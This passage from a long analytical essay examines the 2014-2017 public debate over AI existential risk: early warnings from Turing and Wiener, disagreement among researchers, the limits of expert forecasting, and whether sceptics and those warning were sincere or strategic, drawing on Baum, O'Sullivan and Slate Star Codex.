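The claim that experts were absent is truer of newspapers than of governments. The House of Commons inquiry heard from the AI researcher Stephen Muggleton, and the White House consulted widely. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2017) records a July 2017 meeting of parliamentarians that the astronomer Martin Rees chaired. The panel included Bostrom; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath; and Edward Felten, a Princeton professor who had been deputy chief technology officer at the White House.

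### Warnings from inside the field

Researchers had been raising the concern since the early years of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Dafoe and Russell cite Wiener's warning as the clear early statement of the problem, and also name I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the risk. Arthur Samuel, who had written one of the first programs that learned to play checkers, published a refutation of Wiener's argument in 1960, arguing that a machine has no will of its own. Brooks's point about volition and the disagreement among insiders were therefore both more than fifty years old.

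Stuart Russell was the best-known insider on the worried side in 2014. He and two others had co-written an article about AI with Hawking, published that April, months before Hawking's BBC interview. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of the debate, cites Russell's textbook as the answer to people who said that no AI expert was concerned. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Even the Fusion interview that presented Ng as someone actually working on AI mentioned a counterexample, Demis Hassabis, who according to Splinter had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

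The longest reply to Naam was Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published in May 2015. It accused Naam of quoting the same few sceptics as everyone else and listed ten living researchers on the other side, all prominent in universities or industry. One was Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, who had told a conference that future AIs "will not be under our control".

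The list refutes the claim that nobody who builds AI was worried, but it is a poor measure of how many were, because its author chose the names by hand and included people who expected rapid progress as well as people who feared it. Hans Moravec, for example, predicted that robots would surpass humanity by 2050 and welcomed them as its heirs. Surveys from the time better represent the whole field, and they show that researchers were divided over how important the problem was.

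Popular Science had also hand-picked its experts. It printed answers from LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the two founders of the AI company Vicarious, all four of whom signed the January 2015 open letter. A Slate Star Codex post argued that the sceptics mostly made two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and that the leaders of the worried side accepted both. If so, the experts whom journalists set against each other disagreed much less than the articles suggested.

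### Does building AI help someone to forecast it?

AI Impacts suggests that people who build AI have some advantages as forecasters, because they may know more about the state of the art and what is happening in the industry, and their decisions often determine what the industry does next. It also warns that quotations from them are a biased sample, because someone has chosen which people and which words to quote.

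Engineers learn about current systems by testing them. If they think a change will improve a speech recogniser, they can find out within days. They get no such feedback on a forecast that human-level AI is a century away, so years of practice need not make the forecast better. The question of what a very capable machine with a misaligned goal would do depends partly on engineering and partly on reasoning about goals and incentives, which philosophers and economists also study. Such reasoning can leave out details an engineer would notice, as LeCun and Zador complained about Russell's coffee robot.

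Ng and Legg had similar credentials, but this did little to narrow the range of their forecasts. Both worked on machine learning and helped to build leading laboratories. Ng told Stanford News that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Legg, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015, expected an AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress in which machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. He was much closer than Ng on the boom. His forecast of human-level AI is very hard to score because he added that "many people won't accept that this has happened". Most researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 still thought human-level AI was many years off.

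One good forecast does not show that Legg had a reliable method, since somebody among many forecasters was likely to be roughly right. David McAllester, a Chicago computer scientist on the Slate Star Codex list, thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He recalled that John McCarthy, who named the field, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years. Unlike Ng, who saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait, McAllester saw it as a reason to start thinking about safety.

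Bengio's change of mind is a problem for the argument from credentials. In 2015 Popular Science presented him as one of the people who would know whether it was time to panic. In a later review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe him as an influential spokesperson for existential risk. Anyone who accepted his authority in 2015 has some reason to accept it now, or else needs to explain what is wrong with his arguments.

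### What did the sceptics stand to gain?

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether doubt about superintelligence could be used for political ends. He defined politicized skepticism as publicly expressed doubt "intended to achieve some outcome other than an improved understanding." His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, to keep governments from regulating cigarettes. Companies and opponents of regulation later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. These campaigns were aimed at officials and the public rather than scientists.

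Baum found only hints of this in AI. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with, and much of their doubt seemed to him to be honest intellectual debate. He gave one exception, the comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, for which Etzioni had apologised.

ITIF's Luddite Award is closer to the tobacco strategy, because a group that usually opposes regulation used ridicule to influence the public and officials. But it also shows a problem with the definition, since Atkinson may have believed everything he wrote and still wanted to change policy, as the organisers of the open letters did. Baum accepts that a statement can have both motives, so a political aim is not enough to show bad faith.

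The comparison with tobacco has another limit. Cigarette companies had to cast doubt on studies that already linked smoking to cancer, but in 2015 nobody had comparable data about superintelligence, so sceptics did not need to manufacture doubt. Baum contrasted climate forecasts, which start from physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, with AI forecasts, which depend on the much vaguer idea of intelligence. He therefore expected doubt about superintelligence to last, and to be very effective if companies ever chose to exploit it. Many of the best-informed judges would also be people who build the technology, which he compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

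The people in the dispute held the following posts.

| Person | Main posts, 2014–2017 | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Chief scientist at Baidu until spring 2017 | Freedom to develop and sell AI products |
| LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook; professor at New York University | Facebook's freedom from regulation; the field's reputation |
| Brooks | Founder, chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics | Sales of robots that work beside people |
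| Etzioni | Chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit; professor at the University of Washington | The field's reputation and funding |
| Russell | Professor at Berkeley; adviser to two institutes that study extreme risks | Grants for safety research |
| Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind, which Google owned | Google's freedom to develop AI |
| Bostrom | Director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Donations to the institute |
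| Musk | Head of Tesla; a founder of OpenAI; investor in Vicarious | Attention, and influence over competitors |

*Posts and possible interests. An interest is not evidence that someone acted on it.*

Baum thought the clearest hint of politics came from academics who wanted to protect their field. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council slashed its support for AI, and a second AI winter followed the excitement of the 1980s. Researchers who remembered this had good reason to dislike grand predictions. In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos attributed this wariness especially to researchers in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Neural-network researchers avoided the label "AI" for a time, partly because they feared unrealistic expectations.

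If sceptics were motivated by fear of another AI winter, they should have objected to exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated dangers. Ng and Brooks did both. Ng complained of hype about "world peace" as well as killer robots, and Brooks mocked forecasts of every kind. Atkinson promised that AI would cure diseases, so the explanation fits him less well. Baum pointed out that AI researchers had plenty of work during the boom, so fear for their livelihoods is a less plausible motive, except perhaps among those who had lived through an earlier bust.

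Many sceptics were also tired of news coverage that invoked the "Terminator". This explains much of their tone and why they tended to argue against film robots. It hardly counts as a hidden interest, though, because the same coverage annoyed Dafoe and Russell, who took long-term risk seriously.

Commercial interest is a more serious possibility. Motherboard, which admired Brooks's 2014 essay, noted that he was telling people to relax while his company developed "a robot whose only function is putting people out of work". Executives from Amazon and Toyota joined him when he answered Musk at MIT in 2017. One of them, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology," according to Axios. All three men worked for companies that regulation might have affected. Baum also mentions Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, but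 treats their motives as conjecture.

ITIF had a similar interest. Perelman said in 2016 that a handful of technology companies provided most of its funding. Such funding would give ITIF a reason to oppose regulation, but it does not show that any company asked for the award or the attack on Musk, who ran a technology company himself.

These interests do not predict people's views very well. Legg and Hassabis had as much to lose from regulation of Google as LeCun had from regulation of Facebook, yet they took the danger seriously. Baum cites a survey of 45 general-AI projects, many of them at large companies, which found that only two dismissed concerns about the technology's risks. He warns that the companies' publicists might still dismiss them, because ExxonMobil's publicity campaigns cast doubt on climate science that its own scientists had confirmed.

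### What did the people giving warnings stand to gain?

Baum also described the opposite strategy, in which a company might warn about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature.

Warning about long-term AI risk brought in little money in 2014–2017. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, while Baidu planned to spend an average of $60 million a year on Ng's laboratory and its new office. But a small organisation can depend heavily on a small sum. MIRI would have struggled if everyone had decided that superintelligence was not dangerous, while Baidu would have survived the opposite conclusion.

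Critics, including the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in an essay, have also argued that the fear came out of Silicon Valley. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied to Chiang that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists had endorsed it before any technology tycoon did. That is a good answer about where the idea came from, but it leaves open whether the tycoons later found it useful.

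James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in December 2025 that they did. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems they warn about. In his account, the warnings help them in several ways:

- Executives appear as humanity's "reluctant guardians", whom the public cannot do without.
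- Investors accept enormous valuations, because ordinary business measures seem irrelevant to a company building the last invention.
- Each company can justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival.
- Politicians spend their time on imagined systems instead of on surveillance, discrimination and working conditions.

O'Sullivan extends the charge to donors and institutes. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have paid for research centres and helped like-minded people into government. Young researchers then go where the funding is. He still credits the early theorists with clarifying questions of control.

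Others have made similar charges. Bareis and colleagues write of "strategic opportunism" that brings its users attention, political power and venture capital. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, thinks people who predict destruction, even sincerely, "serve the same interests" as those who promise paradise. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. In September 2026 Ng called the latest warnings a wave of public relations.

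OpenAI's history gives the charge some support, because Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's warnings both came with a reason to support their own projects. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to New Humanist, which adds that he has since become more optimistic. Musk accused DeepMind in 2016 of wanting one mind to rule the world, and now asks people to trust his own AI company.

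The evidence about governments is more mixed than O'Sullivan suggests. He complains that President Biden's 2023 order put its strongest duties on developers of very large models. But those developers were the leading laboratories, so the warnings had brought them more regulation. He could answer that large companies can afford rules that would ruin a small rival. A harder test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. Altman had signed the Center's statement on extinction a year earlier, yet OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition fits the suspicion that a company can warn about extinction without accepting much of a burden itself. It also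 shows that a safety institute and a laboratory can want opposite policies.

The review by Bareis and colleagues is better evidence about scholarship than about motives. They narrowed 233 search results to 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. But they make their charge of opportunism in the introduction, as a reason for doing the review, and the 81 papers do not test it. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly attacked the people who worry about it.

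### How could anyone tell sincere claims from strategic ones?

The best evidence would be internal documents like those that showed tobacco companies privately contradicting their public statements about smoking. Nobody has published anything comparable about the AI sceptics of 2014–2017. Russell said, in a remark quoted on Slate Star Codex, that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" the issue was very serious. If he was right, some of them kept quiet about their worry, perhaps to protect their reputations. But he gave no names, and the researchers may have voiced concern to him out of politeness.

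It also helps to check whether people's views change when their interests do. LeCun has left Facebook's parent company, Ng has left Baidu, and Brooks's company, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018, but all three still reject the warnings. This is fairly good evidence that they are sincere, though LeCun and Ng still have careers in AI to protect. Bostrom was writing about the danger in 2002, when hardly anyone would pay for such work, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Altman grew more optimistic as his company became more valuable, which looks more suspicious, but he may have learned something from building the systems.

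A third sign is whether people's actions match their words. Musk wrote that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety". But when Popular Science asked Vicarious, in which he had invested partly to keep an eye on AI, how much time it spent guarding against superintelligence, the magazine found that the company was doing nothing. This shows that his reassurance about the industry was too general, though not that he was insincere, since he may have meant other companies.

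Even a proven motive would matter only for claims people must take on trust. Suppose a listener thinks AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an honest expert would say "safe" 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. Hearing that expert say "safe" should raise the listener's confidence in safety from 50% to 75%. If half of all experts would say "safe" whatever they believed, the same statement should raise it only to 59%, and if all of them would, the listener's confidence should stay at 50%. A motive to say "safe" therefore weakens the testimony without making it evidence of danger, and the same calculation applies to warnings.

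Forecasts such as "centuries away" or "within a decade" are largely testimony, so it is reasonable to ask who is making them and why. A listener can check an argument that states its premises. The arithmetic of the coffee robot is the same whether a worried professor or a Facebook executive does it, and the objection that a real robot would face other risks is equally strong whoever raises it. In a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticised both the case for AI risk and the attitudes of people who believe it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addressed these separately. It began with the broader implications of his talk, then examined whether the core idea was right, and ended with how people were conducting the discussion.
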